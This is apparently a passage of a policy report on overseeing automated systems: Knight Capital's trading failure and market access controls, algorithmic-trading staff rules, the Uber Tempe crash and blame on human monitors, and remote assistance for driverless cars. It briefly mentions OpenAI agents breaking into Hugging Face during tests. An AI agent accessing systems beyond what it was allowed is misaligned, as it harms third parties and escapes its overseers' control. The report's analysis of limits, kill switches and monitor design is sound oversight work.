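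Knight relied on people watching a screen that showed positions after the trades had happened. The screen sent no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure and didn't display the limits, so staff had to remember them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw large positions building up when the market opened, but couldn't quickly tell where they came from and had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system.

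Knight had missed an earlier chance to find these weaknesses. In October 2011 one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to produce live price quotes, which cost the firm nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether its other systems could also send bad orders.

### The market access rule

When the failure happened, Knight had been subject to a rule against this kind of error for more than a year. The SEC adopted it, the market access rule, in November 2010. According to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), the rule applies to brokers that can trade directly on an exchange, including when customers trade through the broker's connection.

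The broker's systems must check orders before they reach the market and block any that would take a customer or the broker itself over a preset credit or capital limit, that have an abnormal price or size, or that look like duplicates.

The broker must control these checks itself, so a customer can't remove a limit. As a narrow exception, the broker can hand some regulatory compliance checks to a customer that is also a broker, is better placed to do them and isn't trading for its own account (JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access*). Most AI agents have no equivalent outside control, since whoever deploys them can often loosen their settings.

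The broker must also review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, less than five months before the failure. The SEC found it defective because it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. This was a drafting mistake, and the chief executive believed the controls complied. More seriously, Knight had never considered in its reviews what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Requiring the chief executive to sign gives the firm's leaders a reason to ask questions, but the certificate gives little assurance if the reviews behind it are poor.

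Knight paid $12 million to settle the first case brought under the rule, according to the SEC (2013), less than 3% of what it had already lost in the market. A trading firm owns whatever its software buys, so it has a strong reason to prevent such mistakes even without a regulator. The company behind a hiring agent has less reason, because rejected applicants bear most of the harm.

Knight had a duty to maintain adequate controls and failed to do so, so the SEC didn't have to prove that anyone intended the trades. A similar duty on AI developers would avoid the problem of proving intent under hacking law. A regulator could have penalised OpenAI for failing to monitor its agents properly during the tests, even if nobody there meant them to break into Hugging Face. But this approach works only for failures of control. Market manipulation generally requires intent, and in *Hugging Face Attack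 Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, the lawyer Joseph Hall asks what could replace intent when no person is behind the crime.

### Who has to register

The US also regulates some of the people who build trading algorithms. Since 30 January 2017, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees US brokers, has required them to register as securities traders and pass an exam called the Series 57. According to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 16-21* (2016), the rule covers staff mainly responsible for designing, developing or significantly changing an algorithm that generates orders or determines how to split them, as well as those who supervise this work day to day.

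If one employee designs a strategy and writes all the code, only that person has to register. If a head trader designs the strategy and a lead developer runs the team that programs it, both must register, but the junior programmers don't have to. FINRA wants each firm to have at least one person who understands both the strategy and the code well enough to judge whether the result is legal. Changing the index that an algorithm follows generally counts as a significant change, but switching to a different data supplier doesn't.

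The registration rule still applies when a firm buys its software. The outside designers of a ready-made algorithm don't have to register, but the employee who monitors its performance does. If the firm commissions an algorithm, the employee who directs the supplier must register too. In every case the firm remains responsible for what the algorithm does.

Registered developers must complete continuing education, and their firm must assign each of them a suitably registered supervisor. The National Law Review's *SEC Approves FINRA Rule Amendment Requiring Registration* points out that registration lets FINRA discipline the individual as well as the firm. The exam mostly covers trading rules, so passing it is weak evidence that someone can find a fault in a program.

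The rule would have covered whoever was mainly responsible for designing SMARS, because the router split orders. It would probably also have covered whoever was in charge of moving the counter in 2005. It probably wouldn't have covered the technician who missed the eighth server, because FINRA excludes the work of connecting an algorithm to a firm's systems. The SEC thought a simple double-check, which doesn't require a licence, could have prevented the failure.

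### The EU's kill switch and five-second alerts

Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), each firm decides what skills its algorithmic trading staff need, trains them and regularly evaluates them. The EU has no common exam for these staff. Risk and compliance staff must have enough authority to challenge the traders.

The regulation covers how to run the software in more detail than the US rule does. A firm must test an algorithm away from live trading, and someone chosen by senior management must authorise its release. The firm must record who made each important change and who approved it.

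Once the algorithm is running, the firm's systems must block orders outside set limits on price, value and volume. They must also have a control almost exactly like the one Knight needed, which counts how many times a strategy has repeated and disables it after a set number until a designated employee turns it back on.

The trader in charge and an independent risk team must both monitor trading in real time, and alerts must reach them within five seconds. Exchanges and regulators must be able to contact these staff at any time. Even so, Knight would have built up about $12 million of unwanted positions in five seconds at its average rate, so fast alerts can't replace automatic limits.

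The regulation also requires a kill function, which lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader or client each order came from. A kill function can't reverse completed trades, so Knight would still have owned the shares it had already bought.

Every year the firm must assess its own algorithms and controls and test whether its systems can handle twice the highest volumes of the previous six months. Senior management must approve the final report. Knight also assessed itself and concluded that it complied, so a good assessment has to consider how each system could fail, not just list the controls.

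In May 2022, a mistake at Citigroup in London tested controls like these, because UK firms follow largely the same rules. A trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares accidentally created a $444 billion order. The bank's systems blocked $255 billion of it, but the rest went to an algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. The hard limits prevented a far larger sale, but they were still much too loose, and the trader was able to dismiss a pop-up warning without reading all of it. UK regulators later fined the bank about £62 million.

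### What regulators have said about AI agents

Financial regulators have mostly applied these existing rules to AI agents. In its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), FINRA included a section on agents for the first time and noted that its rules apply whatever technology a firm uses. It suggested that firms consider how to track an agent's actions, restrict what it can do and decide where a person should be involved.

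FINRA's Greg Ruppert wrote in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a January 2026 post, that brokers are beginning to explore agents that devise strategies and carry out trades. The post created no new requirements. In December, FINRA suggested that firms keep agents away from trading, payment and account-modification systems, keep detailed logs, and decide who can shut an agent down (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). A firm that followed the first suggestion for every agent could not use agents to trade. A quarter of member firms now report using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier, but that figure includes simple uses such as summarising documents.

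The EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), published a non-binding briefing on algorithmic trading in February. It expects firms to consider how AI affects their algorithms in their annual self-assessments (Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence ESMA supervisory briefing*). Trading counts as algorithmic if a computer sets any detail of the order, such as its price, even when people intervene (JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*). A firm therefore can't avoid the rules by having a trader approve each of its agent's orders.

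In June, House Democrats asked the SEC about AI agents on retail brokerage platforms and whether AI developers would be accountable (Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*). In October, the SEC (2026) listed "super intelligence" among its examination priorities, but its announcement didn't mention agents.

A customer who uses an agent to trade doesn't have to register, because FINRA's rule covers only people who work for or with a broker. The market access rule still limits the orders the agent can send through the broker. But these limits mainly protect the broker and the market, so the agent could still lose all of the customer's savings through a series of small, valid trades.

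It is also unclear when a change to an AI agent requires a registered person. FINRA defines a significant change as a change to the algorithm's code that affects its strategy. A trader could completely change an agent's strategy by rewriting one sentence of its prompt, without touching what most programmers would call code. FINRA would do better to define a significant change by its effect.

### Which controls would work for other agents

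Trading suits hard limits unusually well because it has three features that many agent tasks lack. Software can instantly check the size of every order and the price of most. Orders reach an exchange through a broker, which is an obvious place to put the limits. The exchange keeps its own record of every trade, which a firm can compare with its logs.

| Trading control | Where it would work for an agent | Where it would fail |
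|---|---|---|
| Maximum order value | Capping each refund at £100 | Deciding whether a refund is fair |
| Limit on repeated orders | Stopping an agent that keeps deleting files | Preventing a single email to the wrong person |
| Cancelling unexecuted orders | Holding outgoing emails for ten minutes | Taking back something said in a phone call |
| Comparing logs with the exchange's records | Checking payments against a bank statement | Checking why a hiring agent rejected someone |

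The controls would work best for agents that make payments. They are less useful when the number of actions is a poor guide to the harm. A limit of 50 emails an hour would stop a lawyer's agent from flooding her clients, but not from sending one client's settlement offer to the other side. The firm would need to require approval for an action like that or block it altogether.

An agent with a web browser and a command line also has many ways to affect the outside world. A company can create something like a broker's checkpoint by sending all of the agent's actions through separate software. This would be expensive for a small firm to build, but a supplier could provide it to many firms. The checkpoint would have to cover every way the agent can act, because a limit on the company's email server doesn't stop the agent from sending email through a personal account it can log in to.

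Kill switches are harder to define outside trading. An exchange can remove an unexecuted order when a firm cancels it, but if a hospital stops an agent halfway through moving appointments to a new system, some patients may not be in either system. EU trading firms must be able to shut down an algorithm without disrupting the market. A wider duty, such as the one in the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, would also need to cover what happens to unfinished work. The hospital would need staff who could finish moving the appointments by hand.

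## The Tempe crash and the blame placed on human monitors

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking and relied on one employee to step in, whereas trading firms must back up their staff with automatic limits. The employee later pleaded guilty to a crime, but prosecutors never charged Uber.

### What the car detected

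Just before 10 pm on 18 March, Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, outside a crosswalk. A Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software was approaching at about 45 mph. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if the software failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

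| Seconds before impact | Software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects a "vehicle" outside the car's path | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and unknown object | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Switches to "bicycle", still outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Switches to unknown object, partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
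| 1.2 | Switches to "bicycle" in the car's path and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The software had never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't predict that she would keep walking into the car's lane. Uber hadn't designed the software to account for people crossing outside crosswalks, although Uber's operator training covered this.

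Uber had also restricted what the software could do in an emergency. Engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so the software waited one second before braking hard, without alerting the operator. After that second, the car braked hard only if doing so could still prevent the crash. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed down gradually, even if braking hard would have made the crash less severe.

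The Volvo's own emergency braking might have saved Herzberg. Uber had disabled it during automated driving because its radar and Uber's could interfere with each other and the brakes couldn't prioritise between the two systems' commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its system switched on. The car missed Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a British research centre got broadly similar results on a test track with a real car and a dummy.

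### What Uber had decided about its operators

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to note the software's mistakes on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to the driver, with a tablet to simplify the note-taking. This let Uber run more cars. Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), based on interviews with Vasquez and her colleagues, reports that Uber denies cost was a factor in the change. Fortune (2019) reports that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people.

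Removing the second operator gave the driver more to do and left nobody to notice if the driver stopped watching. Two operators whom Uber fired for using their phones told Wired that they wouldn't have done so with a colleague in the car. Five days before the crash, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division emailed executives urging them to bring back the second operator.

Uber banned operators from using phones and had a camera pointing at the driver, but supervisors rarely checked the footage. They still caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed footage of Vasquez before the crash. That night, she looked down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and she glanced down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash.

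Arizona required very little of Uber. An order of 1 March 2018 required companies testing cars with nobody inside to confirm in writing that the cars met federal safety standards and could reach a reasonably safe state if the software failed. Companies that kept a person in the car, as Uber did, didn't have to submit anything. The state in effect counted the operator as a safeguard without checking whether the company had made the job workable.

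### The legal outcome

Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter ten days after the crash, and later with her parents and son. The daughter told Wired that the first settlement was in the low millions of dollars. The company paid for the harm, as employers usually do when an employee injures someone at work, but the settlements did not determine who was criminally responsible.

The county's prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019), the county attorney there, concluded without giving reasons that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". Lack of intent makes it hard to prosecute OpenAI for hacking, but it wouldn't have protected Uber, because negligent homicide doesn't require intent. Polk returned the case and recommended that an expert work out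 what the driver would or should have seen.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Because she pleaded guilty, no jury considered how much of the blame belonged to Uber.

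### The case for and against blaming the driver

The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Vasquez had completed three weeks of training and knew that Uber banned phones. Hulu records show that her personal phone was streaming a talent show throughout the drive.

She also had time to act. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before the impact and needed 2.1 seconds to stop under full braking. By the NTSB's estimate, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond. The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor oversight, Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak regulation as contributing factors. (The NTSB doesn't assign legal fault, and nobody can use its reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages.)

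The main argument for the defence is that people are bad at supervising reliable machines. They gradually stop paying attention, and the effect gets worse as the machine fails less often. Researchers call this automation complacency. Vasquez had driven this route 73 times in automated mode, and in the 39 minutes before the crash the car had signalled her to take over once. Wired reports that Google ended a trial in 2013 because employees meant to supervise its cars typed on their phones and even fell asleep. Uber could have known about this risk when it removed the second operator. Vasquez's lawyer told the judge that with only one person in the car, a crash was a matter of "when".

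Visual Expert, a human factors website, argues that the NTSB contradicted itself by describing how badly people supervise automation and then naming the driver as the cause. That goes too far, because complacency explains why a person's attention drifts but is a weaker excuse for starting a television show before the car reaches a public road. According to the NTSB, the driver was looking at her personal phone, which she had put in the console. But her lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and she was looking at her work phone, at a messaging program that Uber employees used, which would still mean she wasn't watching the road.

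*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a post from the Arizona State Law Journal, raises the question of whether anyone can reasonably be expected to respond instantly. Vasquez had some time to respond, but at the lower end of the NTSB's estimate, a driver who took two seconds to recognise the danger and brake would have had no time to spare.

Convicting Vasquez of endangerment therefore seems defensible. The decision not to charge Uber is harder to defend, because Uber knew that operators were using their phones and still relied on the driver as the only effective protection against a fault it expected its software to have.

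### The moral crumple zone

According to SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this pattern the moral crumple zone in 2019. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

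Vasquez fits the description only partly, because Elish's term is for people who had little control over the failure. She had no say over the software or the staffing, but she could have taken over at any moment by touching the brake. It helps to separate three things that a monitor may or may not have:

- **Knowledge** means being able to tell that something is going wrong, and understanding enough about the system to know what to do.
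- **Power** means being able to stop or change what the system does, without having to fight the employer over it.
- **Time** means having long enough to notice, decide and act before the harm occurs.

Vasquez had the power to intervene, and would have had a little time to do so if she had been watching. She could only know about the danger by seeing it herself, because the software warned her just 0.2 seconds before the impact.

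### Workers who answer for AI decisions

Office workers usually have more time than a test driver but may lack the other two. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 US workers who regularly used AI systems at work: six in healthcare, five in finance and five in management. Each interview took about 90 minutes at the person's workplace, where they described and demonstrated the system. The researchers then compared who made each decision, who could change it and who had to explain it.

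They found three arrangements. In healthcare, the AI assisted doctors. For example, it flagged a possible bleed on a scan, and a doctor decided what to do. The doctors remained responsible for the decision and mostly wanted to know when the software was likely to be wrong.

In finance, the AI was an "arbiter" that approved or refused loans, and bank staff had to tell the customers. One banker said, "even though I didn't make the decision, I still have to explain it". Another described a customer who referred someone in a very similar situation. The two got opposite answers, and he could only apologise. Two branch managers had seen refusals that they thought were unfair because the customer's bankruptcy was due to medical bills or a natural disaster, but they had little opportunity to add that information to the system.

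Lee and colleagues call these staff "explainers-of-record". Although they had plenty of time, they couldn't see the reasons for a refusal and had little power to change it.

In management, the AI assigned shifts or recommended whom to hire, and its output became the default. Workers could depart from it, but as one recruiting director said, "If you disagree, you have to explain yourself to the team." Some rules, such as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, require an overseer who can overrule an AI system. An employee may have that power but rarely use it, because agreeing with the system is easier and safer.

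The study helps describe how these jobs work, but it can't show how common they are. All the arbiters were in finance and all the assistants in healthcare, so some of the differences between them may come from the industry rather than the AI. The interviews covered only workers, not customers or the managers who had bought the systems. They also date from 2024 or earlier, since a design study published that year had already used them. Most of the systems were loan-approval, scheduling or diagnostic software, not agents that plan and carry out tasks. The bankers described awkward conversations, not being fired or prosecuted, so the study is better evidence about who has to give explanations than about who gets punished.

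A longer study reached a similar conclusion. Anne-Sophie Mayer, Elmira van den Broek and Tomislav Karačić spent several years studying banking, recruitment and biotechnology, and reported their findings in *Harvard Business Review* in July 2026. According to SmarterArticles, they found that employers expect workers to "communicate, justify, and defend the AI-generated decisions they did not make". Some employees kept learning from the people to whom they explained the decisions. Employees who couldn't do so tended to feel pressure to accept the AI's answer. This pressure may make bank staff less likely to catch the system's mistakes, even when the bank hopes they will.

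Each step in an agent's work can also leave less moral responsibility with anyone involved. A 2026 paper in *Digital Society*, summarised by SmarterArticles, calls this a "responsibility cascade". Suppose one agent drafts a supplier contract, a second checks the prices and a third sends the payment after a clerk clicks "approve". If the price was wrong, everyone involved can point to another step, but the clerk's name is on the approval. The paper is conceptual, so it can't show how often this happens.

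Several decisions at Uber likewise seemed tolerable partly because Vasquez was there to watch the road. Engineers accepted a one-second delay in braking, Uber disabled the Volvo's brakes, and managers removed her colleague because the tablet made her job easier. A safety manager should have added up how much depended on her, but Uber's self-driving unit had given that role to its head of operations, who had other duties and no experience in safety management. The unit also had no safety division or formal safety plan.

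### What a fair oversight job needs

Different monitors lack different things, so the same remedy won't work for all of them.

| Monitor | Knowledge | Power | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test driver in Tempe | Clear view of the road, but almost no warning from the software | Full control of the car | Two to four seconds, if watching |
| Staff at Knight Capital | Saw large positions but not their cause | Could disconnect the router, but had no procedure for it | About 45 minutes |
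| Bank employee explaining a refusal | Not told the reasons | Little | Plenty |
| Recruiter checking 6,000 rejections a week | Has the applicants' files | Can overrule the agent | 18 seconds each |

Employers should tell monitors what the system handles badly and make sure alerts arrive while monitors can still act. Uber's software would have had to alert the driver as soon as it had trouble classifying an object ahead, even if that caused some false alarms. Bank staff would need the main reasons for a refusal and an idea of what the customer could change.

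Overseers who have the power to stop an agent also need protection when they use it. An overseer who stops an agent and turns out to be wrong shouldn't have to defend the decision more than one who let the agent continue. The two branch managers needed a way to record that a flood had caused a bankruptcy, and someone with the authority to reconsider the loan.

The employer should test whether people have enough time, using ordinary staff at the end of a normal shift. It could stage failures on a closed track or add faulty cases to a reviewer's queue, then count how many the monitors catch. If most trained people miss a failure, the employer should treat the miss as a design fault and not discipline whoever was on duty. The same test would suit the remote staff who now support driverless cars.

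Monitors also need help staying alert, and a backup for when their attention lapses. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, kept the Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second delay. It also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a break after two, and let any employee ask for testing to stop over a safety concern. According to Uber's own simulation, its newer software would have started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

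If an employer has done all this, it is fair to blame a monitor who deliberately ignores the job, but still harsh to blame one whose attention wanders for a moment. Naming one accountable person for every agent, as management advice recommends, gives the employer someone to blame but doesn't meet any of these conditions.

Uber's new cameras also sound a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds, and send a report to a supervisor. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, Vasquez had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. The later system would have warned her then, and a supervisor could have taken her off the road before the crash.

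## Remote staff for driverless cars and drones

When a driverless taxi gets stuck, people in an office help it, working as either remote drivers or remote assistants. A remote driver steers and brakes the vehicle while watching live video. A remote assistant provides information the software requests, such as whether the road ahead is closed, and the software does the driving.

A remote driver is in much the same position as the operator in the 2018 Tempe crash, except that the video arrives slightly late and the driver can't feel the car move. A remote assistant supervises by exception, usually when the car's software sends a request for help. If the software doesn't detect a problem, the assistant probably won't find out in time.

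Companies stress that their remote assistants don't drive. Koopman (2026) argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that what matters is whether the car and the assistant are safe enough together. This is a fair point, since an assistant who gives a wrong answer can cause a crash without steering the car. But the distinction between assisting and driving still helps in deciding what skills each job needs.

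### Where advice becomes driving

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April 2026. The DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a remote driver as anyone who performs part of the driving, such as steering or braking, in real time from outside the vehicle. A remote assistant can give the car information or advice, set it a new goal or alert it that it needs to stop safely. According to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department matched both definitions to an engineering standard after companies objected to its earlier wording.

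Some remote jobs are hard to classify as either assisting a car or driving it. Tesla has said that its remote staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 mph, which would make them remote drivers in California. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, says it doesn't use remote driving, but some of its US staff can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph to get out of a traffic lane, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). Waymo says this has happened only in training. Whether it counts as driving probably depends on whether the software still steers and brakes for obstacles.

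### Qualifications in California

The rules demand much more of a remote driver than of an assistant.

| | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| State permit | Required for each person | Not required |
| Driving licence | Valid for the type of vehicle and held for three years | Any valid licence |
| Driving record | At most one violation point, no at-fault crash causing injury or death, and no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years | No requirement |
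| Training | Company trains, tests and certifies the person for each driving task | Company trains, tests and certifies the person for each type of request |
| Fatigue | Company must explain how it will reduce fatigue. Drivers of heavy trucks also have limits on their hours | No requirement |

The same requirements apply to commercial services under California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*.

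The California DMV planned to require a permit for each remote assistant but then removed the requirement, as shown in a January draft, *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The department's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), still mentions permitting requirements for both remote drivers and assistants, but the adopted text has one only for drivers.

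Because remote assistants have no permit to revoke, the state has no direct way to remove a careless one. It relies on the company, which designs the training, sets the test and decides who passes. There is no state exam, though the company must give the DMV an updated course outline when it makes important changes. This resembles the EU's approach to trading staff and is weaker than the US approach.

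The DMV has confirmed that a foreign licence meets the licence requirement, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a June hearing. An assistant can therefore advise cars in San Francisco without having taken a US driving test.

Both drivers and assistants must be able to stop the car and keep it stopped. They must also be able to let emergency workers move it, or move it as those workers direct. An assistant's command to stop is therefore more powerful than any advice to go. This is sensible because an unnecessary stop is usually less dangerous than an unsafe manoeuvre, although stopping on a railway crossing is an exception.

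California doesn't limit how many cars one remote assistant can support. The company must make a "safety case", a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough for public roads. It must describe how the company decides how many assistants to have available, its response times, the data that assistants see, and the average and maximum connection delay. The DMV can reject an inadequate safety case, but a company can't tell from the rules what delay or staffing level would be inadequate.

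### When the fire brigade calls

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more on 1,593 occasions. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive personally to demand that the cars leave the streets.

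Since 1 July 2026, driverless car companies have had to answer calls to a dedicated emergency line within 30 seconds, and the person who answers must know what the car is doing. Emergency workers near a car must also be able to reach such a person within 30 seconds through a two-way voice device.

Officials can also send an electronic message telling driverless cars to leave or avoid an area, for example around a fire. The company then has two minutes to pass the instruction to its fleet. Neither this rule nor the one on answering the telephone sets a deadline for moving a car, so a company could comply with both and still have a car blocking a fire engine ten minutes later.

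Companies must now report such failures every month. A report on a stranded car must include how long it was stopped, whether a remote assistant tried to help and whether it blocked emergency workers. But according to the California State Assembly paper, the definition covers only cars that someone has to retrieve or drive away. A car that blocks a lane for eight minutes until an assistant gets it moving might not count, even though the reporting form has an option for cars that moved on an assistant's command.

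The monthly reports began only 120 days after the rules took effect, so they can't yet show whether the rules have improved anything. They also don't include how often cars ask assistants for help. California has stopped requiring reports of every "disengagement", when someone or something switches off the automated driving, because the DMV found they gave little useful information about safety. The DMV may be right, but the public now knows even less about how much the cars depend on people.

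### A traffic ticket without a fine

Since 1 July, police officers who see a driverless car break a traffic law have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company, because there is no driver to ticket. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice in the car with the registration papers or gives it to a company representative. The company must pass it on to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it, or within 24 hours if the officer has marked it for priority review because the car's driving seemed dangerous.

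The notice has no set penalty, and the California State Assembly paper says it is unclear what the DMV will do with it. A human driver who runs a red light can expect a fine and eventually a suspended licence. After a traffic stop, the procedure relies on the company to report its own violation. If an officer issues the notice in other circumstances, such as after watching a car drive past, the officer must send the DMV a copy. Requiring officers to send a copy every time would be an easy improvement.

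But the DMV can use what it learns to restrict a company's operations. It can reduce the number of cars in an area, shorten their hours, keep them off certain roads or require a person on board. If it finds an imminent hazard, it can act immediately. The company can then ask the DMV to lift the restriction by providing data showing it has fixed the problem.

Before April, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit. When cars from General Motors' Cruise repeatedly blocked emergency workers in August 2023, the department had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet. That October a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the person 20 feet. Cruise lost its driverless permit after claims that it had shown officials a video of the crash but paused it before the dragging. The power to halve a fleet is more useful than the power to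 close a company because a regulator is more likely to use it, though it still depends on the company telling the truth.

The rules may change again. Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, reports that the Teamsters union has promised a legal challenge and that some state and federal policymakers want to overturn the rules. Some design requirements, such as the two-way voice device, may also conflict with the federal government's authority over vehicle safety.

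### How many cars each assistant supports

Waymo's *Advice, not control*, a company post of 17 February 2026, reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. Each week, the cars drove more than 4 million miles and provided more than 400,000 rides.

There are roughly 43 vehicles for each remote assistant on duty. If 70 assistants are on duty at all times, they work 70 × 168 = 11,760 hours a week, and the fleet averages about 340 miles and 34 rides per assistant-hour.

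Waymo's assistants answer requests as the cars send them and don't continuously monitor any car. The company has 3,000 cars and 70 assistants, or about 43 cars per assistant, but not all the cars are on the road at once, so the number of active cars per assistant is lower. The 70 also include a specialist team in the US that deals with crashes and emergency workers, so fewer than 70 people may be available for routine questions.

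The ratios also don't measure how busy assistants are. If one ride in ten needs a minute of help, an assistant handling 34 rides an hour works for about three and a half minutes of each hour. If every ride needs a minute, the assistant works for 34 minutes, and requests will often arrive while they are already helping another car. Waymo hasn't published the number of requests, and its staffing is consistent with either rate.

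An average is least useful when many cars need help at once. Suppose a power cut stops 700 cars and each needs three minutes of an assistant's time. If all 70 assistants worked on nothing else, the last cars would wait 27 minutes before anyone looked at them. A regulator should ask how quickly a company can respond during a city-wide failure. A fixed ratio of cars to assistants would be easier to check, but it would require too many assistants for cars that rarely need help and could allow far too few for cars that often do.

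### What seven companies told Senator Markey

In February, Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, sent seven companies 14 questions about remote assistance. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) sets out their answers. All seven refused to disclose how often their remote assistants help.

| Company | One-way network delay, in milliseconds | What else it disclosed |
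|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not disclosed | Assistants can't drive its trucks |
| May Mobility | 100–140, with a worst case of 500 | Assistants suggest or approve driving choices |
| Motional | 300 from car to assistant, 80 back | A few assistants with physical disabilities don't have a US licence |
| Nuro | 200 | All its assistants are in the US |
| Tesla | Not disclosed | Remote staff can drive at up to 10 mph |
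| Waymo | 150 to US staff, 250 to staff abroad | Half of its assistants are abroad |
| Zoox | Worst case of 333 | Cars would not act on outdated guidance that is unsafe |

May Mobility told the senator that it withheld its figures because its technology changes quickly and companies measure assistance differently, so the numbers could mislead. Inconsistent measurement is a reason to adopt a common definition, which a regulator could write. Companies already report crashes to the federal government in a standard format, and they could report requests for help per 1,000 miles the same way.

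A car travelling at 25 mph covers about 5 feet during a 150-millisecond delay and 9 feet during a 250-millisecond delay. Such delays matter much more to a remote driver than to an assistant advising a stopped car. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but no research or federal standard has established what delay is too long for remote assistance.

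Markey had also asked how long a person takes to start dealing with a request, but the published figures cover only the one-way travel time of the signal. If an assistant needs ten seconds to pick up a request and understand the scene, an extra tenth of a second of signal delay makes almost no difference.

### Assistants abroad

Waymo was the only one of the seven with assistants outside the US, and it confirmed at a Senate hearing in February that some are in the Philippines. They need a local driving licence, not an American one. The office of Markey, a Democrat, argues that using overseas assistants adds risks to road safety, privacy and cybersecurity. Carter (2026), a Republican congressman from Georgia, shares the concern and asked the transport secretary to investigate the practice.

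Waymo replies that its assistants provide "advice, not control" and that the car can reject their suggestions. It says it checks their driving and criminal records and tests them for drugs, colour blindness and spatial awareness. The more complex work, such as talking to emergency services, stays with the US team. Waymo also told the senator that network quality matters more than distance. Its own delay is two-thirds longer for staff abroad, but for the reason above, delay is probably the weakest objection.

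Unfamiliarity with local traffic law seems more serious. The NTSB found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. American drivers learn to stop for such a bus, but many countries have no equivalent rule. Markey's office asks whether the assistant had a US licence but doesn't establish the answer, so the incident isn't evidence that overseas staff make more mistakes. A short test on local traffic rules would deal with the problem wherever the assistant works.

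The incident is better evidence about the car. All seven companies told Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. But a car requests help because its software can't resolve a situation, so the software may have no good basis for rejecting a wrong answer. It can override advice that would make the car hit an obstacle its sensors detect, but it is much less able to check an answer about the meaning of a sign or a flashing light.

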